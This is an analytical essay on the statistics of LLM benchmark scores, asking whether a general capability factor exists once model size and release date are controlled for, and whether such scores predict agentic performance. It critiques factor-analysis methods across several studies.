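The research group Epoch AI measured how similarly 17 benchmarks ranked models. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If models mainly had separate skills in mathematics and programming that varied independently, we would expect a much larger gap.

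Some individual correlations are very uncertain because a pair of benchmarks could share as few as five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median of many pairs is more reliable, although a wide range of release dates can raise all the correlations.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component explained about half of the variance in benchmark scores. The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It estimated each missing score from the scores of the five most similar models, which may have made the scores look more correlated than they are.

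A second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights for agentic tasks, such as office work in a simulated company (0.42) and operating a computer (0.35), and negative weights for understanding video (−0.35) and the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI.

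Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found far more dimensions. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they call skills. Tasks load much more strongly on some factors than on others. For example, nine tasks have loadings of 0.78 or more on general language understanding, but none has a loading above 0.38 on social and ethical judgment. The eight factors changed little when Maimon and colleagues left out 30% of the models at random, but they fit newer models less well. Factors calculated from 48 older models reproduced those models' scores with an average squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for newer models.

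### Why do the studies count different numbers of factors?

| Study | Models | Tests | How it chose the number of factors | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then comparison of fit | A general factor and one group factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser criterion and a threshold of 85% of the variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
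| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | One factor |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rule used to decide how many factors to keep. In Zhu's data the first eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second 0.91. The second eigenvalue in random data of the same shape would usually be below 1.57, and 0.91 doesn't exceed that threshold, so parallel analysis kept only the first factor. But the first component explains 79.4% of the variance and the second another 7.6%, so a rule that keeps enough components to explain 85% of the variance would keep both.

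The Kaiser criterion, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, tends to keep too many, especially when there are many tests and few models. If 60 models had random scores on 44 tasks, the largest eigenvalue would typically be a little above 3, so many factors produced by chance would pass the cutoff. Some of the eight skills, particularly those with low loadings, may not be real.

Parallel analysis can also miss small factors that are real. Zhu tested this by hiding the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicting them from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, an average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, while three factors explained 81%. The second and third factors seem to contain useful information, even though they were too small for parallel analysis to keep. But the three factors predicted better than the average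 only with linear methods. The average did better with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

Rotation, a step that makes factors easier to interpret, can hide a general factor completely. In the earlier example of two programming tests and two web research tests, a general factor and two group factors reproduced the correlations. Two uncorrelated factors with no general factor reproduce them equally well if each test has a loading of 0.75 on one factor and 0.20 on the other. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated, so there could still be a strong general factor whose variance the rotation has spread among their eight skills.

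The studies also used different tests. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of text prediction, so that skill could form its own factor. The twelve tests that Ilić and Gignac used included none. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) treats the number of significant dimensions as a minimum, because an ability will not show up if no benchmark tests it or if the models in the sample hardly differ in it.

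Even accurate descriptions of the same result can give different numbers of factors. Kearns describes Ilić and Gignac's solution as a two-factor model, while Zhu cites the study mainly for its general factor.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. It uses a version of the formula from item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of individual questions:

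score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues estimate capabilities of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o should score about 22% and GPT-5 about 79%.

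They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0. The published index uses a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, according to Epoch AI.

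Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, so many comparisons depend on other models. An early model and a recent one might share no useful benchmark, because the early one scores near 0% on hard tests and the recent one near 100% on easy tests. Models from the years between have informative scores on both hard and easy tests, which places all the benchmarks on one scale.

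Epoch AI calls the assumption of a single capability over-simplified, but Ho and colleagues chose it to see how well the simplest version would work, and it works quite well. On average, the formula explained 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

Some of the remaining errors have a pattern. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. Several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better. The index can't show these uneven strengths, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its field, so it also publishes separate indexes for areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity.

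The index is therefore a good summary but weak evidence for a single underlying ability. It would give each model one capability number even if there were several independent abilities, and only the size of the errors would reveal them. The numbers also depend on the choice of benchmarks, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make its questions count about twice as much. The numbers don't describe base models alone, because some scores come from outside sources that tested different models with different scaffolds.

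### One ability, or many that developers pay for?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes models better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. These abilities improve together only because customers want all of them and developers fund the work.

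AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, as we would expect in a contingent world. Early large language models looked more like what we would expect in a deep world, because training them to predict ordinary web text was enough for them to beat specialized programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look nearly the same under either explanation:

| World | What determines a score |
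| --- | --- |
| Deep | The model's general ability + a remainder specific to the benchmark |
| Contingent | The developer's overall investment + extra attention to the skill that the benchmark tests |

If the first term accounts for 73% of the variance in every score and the second terms are unrelated across benchmarks, any two benchmarks will correlate at 0.73 in both worlds. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73. New model releases also look the same in both worlds. Google's release table for Gemini 3 showed the model ahead on nineteen varied benchmarks, and either one improved ability or nineteen separate efforts could have produced those results.

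If a company puts all its effort into programming, its models' mathematics should also improve in a deep world but not in a contingent one. Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is slight because a general ability can exist alongside narrower ones, as it seems to in people. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries also suggests that they don't expect general improvements to be enough. But they might buy the same material in a deep world if practice in one industry improved a model's work in others.

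A more direct check would be to test whether a benchmark that is unusual for language models still correlates with the general dimension. Epoch AI points out that this is hard because outsiders don't know what developers included in training. Benchmarks on which leading models fail also attract more attention, so the well-known examples may be unrepresentative.

Haznitrama and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. They gave ten models text and image versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks, which is consistent with a general capability factor. But one part, in which the model picks the picture that completes a pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. Some models described shapes that were not in the pictures, so this part may have tested perception as much as reasoning.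 And with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

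## Is the factor only model size and release date?

Newer language models do better than older ones on almost every test, and larger models usually do better than smaller ones. In a sample that mixes sizes and release dates, scores on any two tests are therefore likely to correlate, even if the tests have nothing else in common. A general factor might then reflect little more than model size and release date.

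Suppose that scores on a law exam and a programming test each correlate at 0.7 with the logarithm of a model's size. If size is the only thing that connects the tests, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The partial correlation is roughly what remains among models of the same size:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AS × r_BS) / √((1 − r_AS²)(1 − r_BS²))

Here A and B are the tests and S is size. If the tests correlate at 0.49, their partial correlation, controlling for size, is 0. If they correlate at 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found, the partial correlation is 0.47. Size could therefore explain much of the positive correlation among tests and still leave a substantial correlation unexplained.

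Animal researchers have a similar problem. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* tests whether dogs' scores on five tasks correlated only because they all decline with age. The same factors remained after removing the effect of age, but age had its strongest effect on the general factor itself. This makes the correction hard to interpret, because if dogs lose general ability as they get older, correcting for age removes real differences in that ability. Increasing model size may likewise be one of the ways developers produce general ability, in which case correcting for size removes some of what we want to measure.

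### Taking out model size

Kearns studied 4,395 open models from a later version of the leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac used. All had scores on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which early language models did worse than the average person. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64.

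In a factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns concludes that this factor is a proxy for model size, but size explained only 47% of the differences between models on it. Kearns also fitted an S-shaped curve of score against size for each task and correlated the residuals, which are the differences between the actual scores and the curve. The average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component still explained 49% of the variance, compared with 62% before.

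To separate size from capability, Kearns proposes a *structured capabilities model*. It gives each language model five capabilities:

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

task score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

Size has a separate weight for each capability, so it can help with one more than another. The remainder allows two models of the same size to differ. The error is specific to one task. Kearns also transforms the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve, which starts at the level of random guessing and flattens out near 100%.

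No single factor dominates in this model, and Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was an illusion created by size. But nearly the same split appears without size in the model:

| Curve | Size in the model? | Fit error (RMSEA, lower is better) | Shares of the largest factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| S-shaped | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
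| S-shaped | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Using an S-shaped curve split the dominant factor into three, and adding model size to the analysis changed almost nothing. The three factors still depend on size, which explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the differences between models on these factors. Kearns lets the factors correlate, so there could also be a general factor that explains those correlations.

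Adding model size improved the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters (lower is better), from 222,038 to 218,743, which confirms that size is informative about scores. The fit error may have been slightly worse because size helps with some tasks directly, while the statistical model lets it act only through the five capabilities.

Kearns then tested prediction by hiding one task at a time and estimating each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns fitted the relationship between these capabilities and the hidden task using the 80% of models that scored lowest on that task, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for an earlier method based on principal components, and 3.56 for size alone.

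The new model's advantage over principal components is weak evidence. The new model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a result at least that good would occur by chance 18% of the time. The difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task about sequences of events. The result for size is much clearer, because size alone did worse than both other methods on all 19 tasks. If the AI systems' shared ability reflected only size, their scores on other tasks would not have improved the predictions so much.

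*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined the six main benchmarks of the same leaderboard. All fifteen correlations between them were positive, and all stayed positive after an adjustment for model size in the 3,502 models whose size was known. The adjustment lowered the correlation between MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about long texts) from 0.50 to 0.32.

In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, however, MATH and MuSR correlated at −0.64, and adjusting for size made almost no difference. Sha and Zhao suspect that the negative correlation comes from the selection of models or differences in training. So the positive manifold remains in the full sample after adjusting for size, but it can disappear in a selected subset.

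### Taking out release date

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released from February 2019 to December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Most of the scores came from developers' own reports, and only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with scores on all five of these tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH, HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component explained 90% of the variance.

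Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the test. Krakauer fitted a straight line through each test's scores over time and kept the residuals, which show whether a model scored above or below the trend for its release date. All ten correlations between the tests' residuals were positive, and they averaged 0.71. The first component explained 77% of the variance in the residuals, and parallel analysis still kept one factor.

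Zhu found something similar in newer models. Release date explained about half the differences on the first factor across 96 configurations. In an analysis with three factors, adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Counting each base model once gave a larger drop of 24 points. After the adjustment, parallel analysis again kept only one factor.

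Newer models have usually been trained with more computing power, so date and scale are hard to separate. Among the 58 models for which Zhu had figures on computing power, adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and computing power lowered it by only 9.3.

Zhu's prediction test supports the same conclusion as Kearns's. On benchmarks of professional work and tool use, release date and model size explained 46% of the variance in scores, while the average of a model's other scores explained 77%. A model's other scores therefore contain information about its performance that its release date and size do not.

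### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell. The evidence is a separate analysis of each period, on four of the five tests (without GPQA Diamond):

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
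| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the factor was strongest when every developer was scaling up the same kind of model. It weakened as developers specialized, built models that reason at length before answering, and gave models tools. Code interpreters and search engines took over procedural work, which freed the model's capacity for problems that require broad knowledge.

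Four models are too few to support the fall to 64% in the variance explained by the first component. Even if four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would explain a little over 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this period as a sign of a second factor. But the eigenvalues for four tests add up to 4, so if the first accounts for 64%, the second cannot be above 1.44. The reported eigenvalues seem to be inflated by a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks, and correcting for this gives about 1.41. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models and calls the two-factor pattern descriptive.

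The part about tools has even less support, because Krakauer's data include each model's name, developer, release date and sometimes its size, but not whether it had tools. Krakauer also says that the benchmarks were designed for models without tools. If the models were tested without them, a code interpreter cannot have done the procedural work. Tools might still have changed what developers trained their models to do, but showing that would require data about training.

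Krakauer's other evidence is that the factor "rotated", meaning that the weights of the tests changed. The largest rotation was 6.4 degrees, when DeepSeek V3 joined the five-test sample. That is a small change, since the old and new weights have a similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical. Removing GPT-4, a much earlier model, rotates the factor by 3.4 degrees. Krakauer also notes that the weight of the programming test fell to 0.20, but this figure comes from a different set of six tests, which only nine models had taken.

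The better evidence for a decline is the fall from 92% to 77% on the five-test set between the two middle periods, each with seven models. Krakauer argues that progress over time cannot explain this fall, because each period is short. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six, so shared progress had more time to raise the correlations in the earlier one. The percentages imply average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. For any one pair of tests, sampling error alone could easily produce a difference that large between two groups of seven models.

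Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between these periods, so differences between models are smaller and measurement error matters more. Scores near the ceiling can distort such trends, as Sha and Zhao found on SWE-bench Verified. The number of dimensions seemed to change as agents improved, but the trend disappeared on the 70 tasks where scores had stayed about equally spread out.

Their leaderboard data allow a larger test of Krakauer's claim. They sorted 4,576 models by average score and measured the effective number of dimensions in successive groups of 500. This number is 1 if a single component explains all the variation in scores and 6 if the six benchmarks are unrelated. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

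This looks like Krakauer's rise and fall, although Sha and Zhao ordered the models by score, not date. They suggest that some developers of the strongest models prioritized reasoning, while others prioritized knowledge or following instructions. These benchmarks didn't test work with tools, so the general factor can weaken among strong models even without tools. Some of the rise may come from the sorting itself, because grouping models with similar total scores lowers the correlations, as it did for the agents with exactly three tools.

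### Do models trade one ability for another?

Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of the 19 models and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a hidden trade-off in which models improve at one kind of task at the expense of another.

Arithmetic alone would produce an average close to this. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the component, from 0.44 to 0.46, so the component is almost the same as a model's total score. Removing it is therefore almost the same as subtracting the model's average from each of its five scores. The five residuals of every model then add up to 0, and so does the variance of their sum. That variance consists of five variances and twenty covariances:

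5v + 20c = 0

If v is the variance of each residual and c is the average covariance, then c = −v/4, and the average correlation is −0.25. Any five tests with equal weights would give this result, whether or not models trade one ability for another. The same problem occurs in questionnaires that ask people to rank options, because ranking one option higher means ranking another lower. According to *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, the average correlation between k scales on such a questionnaire is −1/(k − 1).

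MATH and GPQA Diamond had a residual correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had one of 0.53, which might indicate two group factors. But these correlations concern only the last 10% of the variance among 19 models, and parallel analysis found no second factor.

Krakauer's adjustment for date is evidence against a trade-off. School arithmetic and graduate-level science had the most negative residual correlation, −0.80, but the two tests correlated at 0.47 when Krakauer removed only the time trend. Models that were good at arithmetic for their date tended to be good at science too. Some were relatively better at one than the other, but that does not mean that improving at one made them worse at the other.

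*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) uses a method that does not force the average below zero. It starts with a psychometric model and adds correlations between the remainders of particular tests where they improve the fit. The remainder for IFEval, which tests instruction following, correlated negatively with those for GPQA and MuSR but positively with the one for mathematics. There may be a real tension between some abilities, but it is much more limited than Krakauer suggests.

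### What remains

The general factor is weaker after correcting for model size or release date, but it remains. The first component explains about half of the variance in Kearns's data with size removed, and about three-quarters in Krakauer's with release date removed. These two figures can't be meaningfully compared because the sets of tests differ too much.

Whether to adjust the correlations for release date depends on their use. Adjusted correlations are more useful for choosing between two models released in the same month, because the general trend doesn't distinguish them. Predicting whether next year's models will be better at most things relies on that trend, so it calls for unadjusted correlations.

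The corrections may also remove too little. Krakauer and Zhu removed only a straight-line trend, and the number of parameters does not measure how much text a model learned from or how good that text was. None of these analyses adjusts for differences in training text, which could create a factor, though text shared by every model could not do so by itself.

Shared training also makes models less independent of one another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares how differently two models seem to generate answers with how much their failures overlap, controlling for capability. If related models tend to fail together, Kearns's sample has the same problem as Ilić and Gignac's.

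Even if size explained the whole factor, we could not tell integrated competence from tool breadth. A larger network might have a better general capacity, or just more room for separate skills. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), size explained 81% of the variance in factual knowledge stored in the model but only about half of the variance in linguistic competence, and knowledge grew twice as fast with size. Size may improve separate abilities at different rates, or one general capacity may matter more for some tests than for others. The correlations that remain between models of the same size and date are just as ambiguous, because they could arise in either Epoch AI's deep world or its contingent one.

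## Do general scores predict work with tools?

Most of the benchmarks behind the general factor consist of questions that a model can answer in one reply, whereas agentic work can take hundreds of steps. Zhu's analysis suggested that general scores predict such work, because the average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variance on four benchmarks of professional work and tool use. But the average used to predict each of the four included the other three, so some of the 77% comes from predicting agentic scores with other agentic scores. Predicting agentic scores from single-reply questions alone is a cleaner test, and the results of studies that have tried it seem to conflict.

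### Early predictions

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, began with 77 pretrained models from 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. These models had learned to continue text but had no further training. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming, truthfulness and understanding of several languages. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret these three components as general capability, reasoning and programming.

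Within a family, these components rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training:

component = efficiency × log(computing power) + starting level

Each family has its own efficiency and starting level. The score on a more complex task then depends only on the components, with the same weights for every family:

score = σ(w₁ × general + w₂ × reasoning + w₃ × programming + constant)

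The formula predicts the same score for two model families with the same three values, even if one needs ten times as much computing power to reach them. It therefore also works for models like GPT-4, whose training details are secret.

To study agentic work, Ruan and colleagues used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of multi-step tasks. They fitted the formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted GPT-4's scores. This is good evidence that ordinary benchmarks contain information about agentic ability, although GPT-4 is only one model. Programming ability contributed most to the predictions, perhaps partly because some AgentBench tasks consist of writing commands for an operating system or a database.

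Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the future. In February 2025 they predicted scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) and RE-Bench (research engineering for machine learning). They used a chain of two predictions:

release date → Elo rating → benchmark score

The general score is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

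They tested the method on 38 models and six benchmarks by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points when they predicted from the first principal component of the other benchmarks, 8.0 from Elo, 10.2 from computing power and 14.6 from release date. General scores predicted better than scale or date, as Kearns and Zhu also found. But none of the six benchmarks involved tools, so this test could not show that the method would work for agents.

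Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which is the effort evaluators put into bringing out a model's abilities. For low elicitation, they ran 17 models with a simple scaffold that provided a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. For high elicitation, they added the best published results from any scaffold. A single general score for a model cannot predict its results at both levels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 33% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

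The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. By January 2026, Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the high-elicitation forecast was slightly too high. The low-elicitation forecast was much too low, because the same model reached about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard with a minimal scaffold that offered only a command line. For Cybench, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, although the model had ten attempts at each challenge. The only forecast for RE-Bench was 0.73 with low elicitation, on a scale where 1 matches an expert's reference solution.

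Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the extra computing time that newer models use for reasoning. Developers had also begun to train models specifically for agentic programming. If that training explains why the forecasts were too low, models improved faster at working as agents than at giving answers that people like, which would suggest that agentic ability is partly separate. But more accurate forecasts would not have been strong evidence for a general factor, because nearly every score rises with release date, and that alone can make a forecast based on release date accurate.

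### Six models with similar exam results

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against using general scores to predict work with tools. Models' results on SWE-bench Verified correlated only weakly with their results on exams (MMLU), programming exercises (EvalPlus) and school arithmetic (GSM8K). Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

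That gap looks fatal to the idea of a general factor, but a strong correlation could easily produce it. Suppose that the two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 across all models, and that scores on SWE-bench Verified have a standard deviation of 20 points. MMLU then explains 64% of the variance, and the part it doesn't explain has a standard deviation of

20 × √(1 − 0.64) = 12 points

Among six models with identical MMLU scores, the expected difference between the best and the worst is about 2.5 standard deviations, or 30 points.

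The correlation also shrinks when models are too similar. If r is the correlation among all models, and u is the spread of general scores in a narrower group as a fraction of the full spread, then the correlation in the narrower group is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 1/5, this is only 0.26. The relationship between the two benchmarks hasn't changed, but the general scores now vary too little to predict much. For the same reason, admissions test scores barely predict grades among students who all had excellent scores.

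The range of models compared could therefore explain why this result differs from the successful prediction of GPT-4, which was far ahead of the models that Ruan and colleagues used to fit their formula. A general score can separate weak models from strong ones well even if it is nearly useless for choosing among the strongest models.

Differences in later training may also partly explain the weak correlation. Qin and colleagues took the general scores from pretrained models and the agentic scores from versions with further training. That further training, for example in how to use a code editor, could raise a model's agentic score but not the general score they compared it with.

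Qin and colleagues wanted a test that developers could use before that training, when a model can't yet follow instructions well enough to act as an agent. They turned records of successful agentic work into 3,727 questions about software and 2,255 about web research. In one kind of question, the model reads the first steps of a repair and writes the next command. In another, it chooses the best plan from several. The wrong options are copies of the right plan with steps removed or reordered.

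Qin and colleagues report that models' scores on these questions correlate closely with their later performance as agents. This suggests that we can measure a pretrained model's potential as an agent if the questions resemble the work. But because every record comes from a successful attempt, a model never has to recover from its own mistakes, which is a large part of real agentic work.

### Choosing questions that predict

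In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) searched existing questions for the ones that best predict agentic results. They drew on nearly 60,000 questions from 19 benchmarks that need no agent, and used them to predict results on four agentic benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and GAIA, a test for general assistants. They wanted to reduce costs, since running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, while most of the questions in the pool cost less than a cent each.

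They chose some questions because results on them ranked the models in nearly the same order as the target benchmark did, and others because the results also captured much of the variation across the whole pool. A weighted sum of a model's results on these questions then predicted its agentic score. With about 100 questions, the average error was under 4 percentage points, the rank correlation was above 0.80, and the method picked the better of two models about 85% of the time.

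With so many questions and only 14 models, some questions will look predictive by luck. If a different random set of seven models answered each question correctly, the chance that those seven were the seven best agents would be 1 in 3,432, so about 17 of 60,000 questions would separate the good agents from the bad ones perfectly by chance. Song and colleagues guard against this by testing each prediction on a model that they left out when choosing the questions. That makes the result believable, but it is still imprecise with only 14 models. If the measured rank correlation were 0.80, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.45 to 0.94.

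The three approaches ask different things of a general score:

| Study | Predictor | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Three components of ordinary benchmarks | Weak models used to predict GPT-4 | Accurate prediction |
| Qin and colleagues | One ordinary benchmark at a time, before further training | Includes six with nearly equal exam scores | Weak correlations |
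| Song and colleagues | About 100 questions selected for each agentic benchmark | 14 models, each predicted from the others | Rank correlation above 0.80 |

PACE is the most useful of these for a developer with a limited budget, but it does little to distinguish integrated competence from tool breadth. Its pool includes questions on planning, calling tools, finding bugs and following instructions. A weighted sum of these separate skills could predict agentic scores as well as a measure of one shared capacity, especially when the weights differ between targets.

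### A separate agentic ability

A Bayesian version of Epoch AI's index, from September 2026, estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. Its developers wanted to include people alongside models, and a single ability score works badly for that. Most people solve the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

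The formula extends the one from item response theory:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, the four a's are the benchmark's loadings on them, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from random guessing, which is 0.25 on an exam with four options per question. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with prior assumptions to produce a range of plausible values for each number.

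The developers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended most purely on each:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, which consist of abstract puzzles |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval and the Remote Labor Index, which consist of long tasks |
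| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests |

Long tasks with tools therefore ended up on their own axis, although nobody had assigned them to one. The four-ability version also predicted held-out scores much better than the one-ability version, by about 1,000 ± 33 in a leave-one-out comparison. But the test-takers included people, and the benchmarks included puzzles that people find easy, so much of the improvement may come from separating people from models. The comparison doesn't show how much comes from separating agentic work from exams.

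A separate axis also doesn't mean an independent ability, because agentic capability could be a group factor below a general one.

Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis settled on two different sets of axes. The developers therefore assumed that a higher group of people, such as experts, is at least as good at everything as a lower one, such as skilled generalists. This assumption alone did not make the runs agree, and they also assumed that each release in a family of models probably improves on the one before, by more if more time has passed.

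With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same axes, and predictions of unseen scores improved by 107 ± 18 compared with using neither. An analysis with three abilities still split in two. The agentic axis therefore depends on the assumptions as well as the scores. Assuming steady improvement could itself make the abilities of successive models rise together.

Four of the ten runs still placed the human groups lower on agentic capability than the other six did, by 2.7 units on average. They also moved 18 small or old models. The six runs imply that the best models reached the level of a skilled generalist around the end of August 2026 and will pass a committee of experts in mid-2027, while the four imply that the best models will soon be ahead of every human group. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well, so the comparison with people is unreliable. This matters less for whether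 agentic work has its own axis, because all ten runs gave the same answer.

The axis may also partly reflect the scaffolds that the models use. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index was new, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. But the newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so an analysis that lists only the model will attribute some of the scaffold's effect to the model.

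### Can one ability make up for another?

The formula with four abilities adds them together, so a model can compensate for a weakness with a strength elsewhere. Statisticians call this a compensatory model. With two abilities, it is

P(success) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

In a non-compensatory model, a task requires every ability at once, and the probabilities multiply:

P(success) = σ(a₁(θ₁ − d₁)) × σ(a₂(θ₂ − d₂))

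Process overlap theory uses a product of this kind. For web research, θ₁ might be reasoning and θ₂ the ability to operate a browser. If both loadings are 1 and all the difficulties are 0, the two formulas give very different predictions for an uneven model:

| Reasoning | Browser use | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 53% |
| 4 | −2 | 88% | 12% |

Both models have the same total, so they are equal under the compensatory formula. If agentic tasks follow the non-compensatory formula instead, a high general score could hide a weakness that ruins an agent's performance.

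The non-compensatory version of the four-ability index did not converge, meaning that the calculation never settled on a stable answer. This is different from settling on an answer that fits badly. A non-compensatory model typically needs a difficulty for every ability, so each benchmark would have eight numbers to estimate instead of five, from data that could barely support the simpler version. Low scores are also less informative than high scores in such a model, because a high score implies that all the required abilities are high, while a low score implies only that at least one is low.

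A semi-compensatory version, which adds terms for combinations of abilities, converged only under heavy constraints and predicted worse. This is slight evidence for the compensatory formula, although the constraints may have caused the worse predictions. Results on individual tasks would be better evidence, particularly for models with very uneven abilities. Benchmark averages mix tasks that need different abilities, and the two formulas can give nearly the same predictions for balanced models once the difficulties are adjusted.

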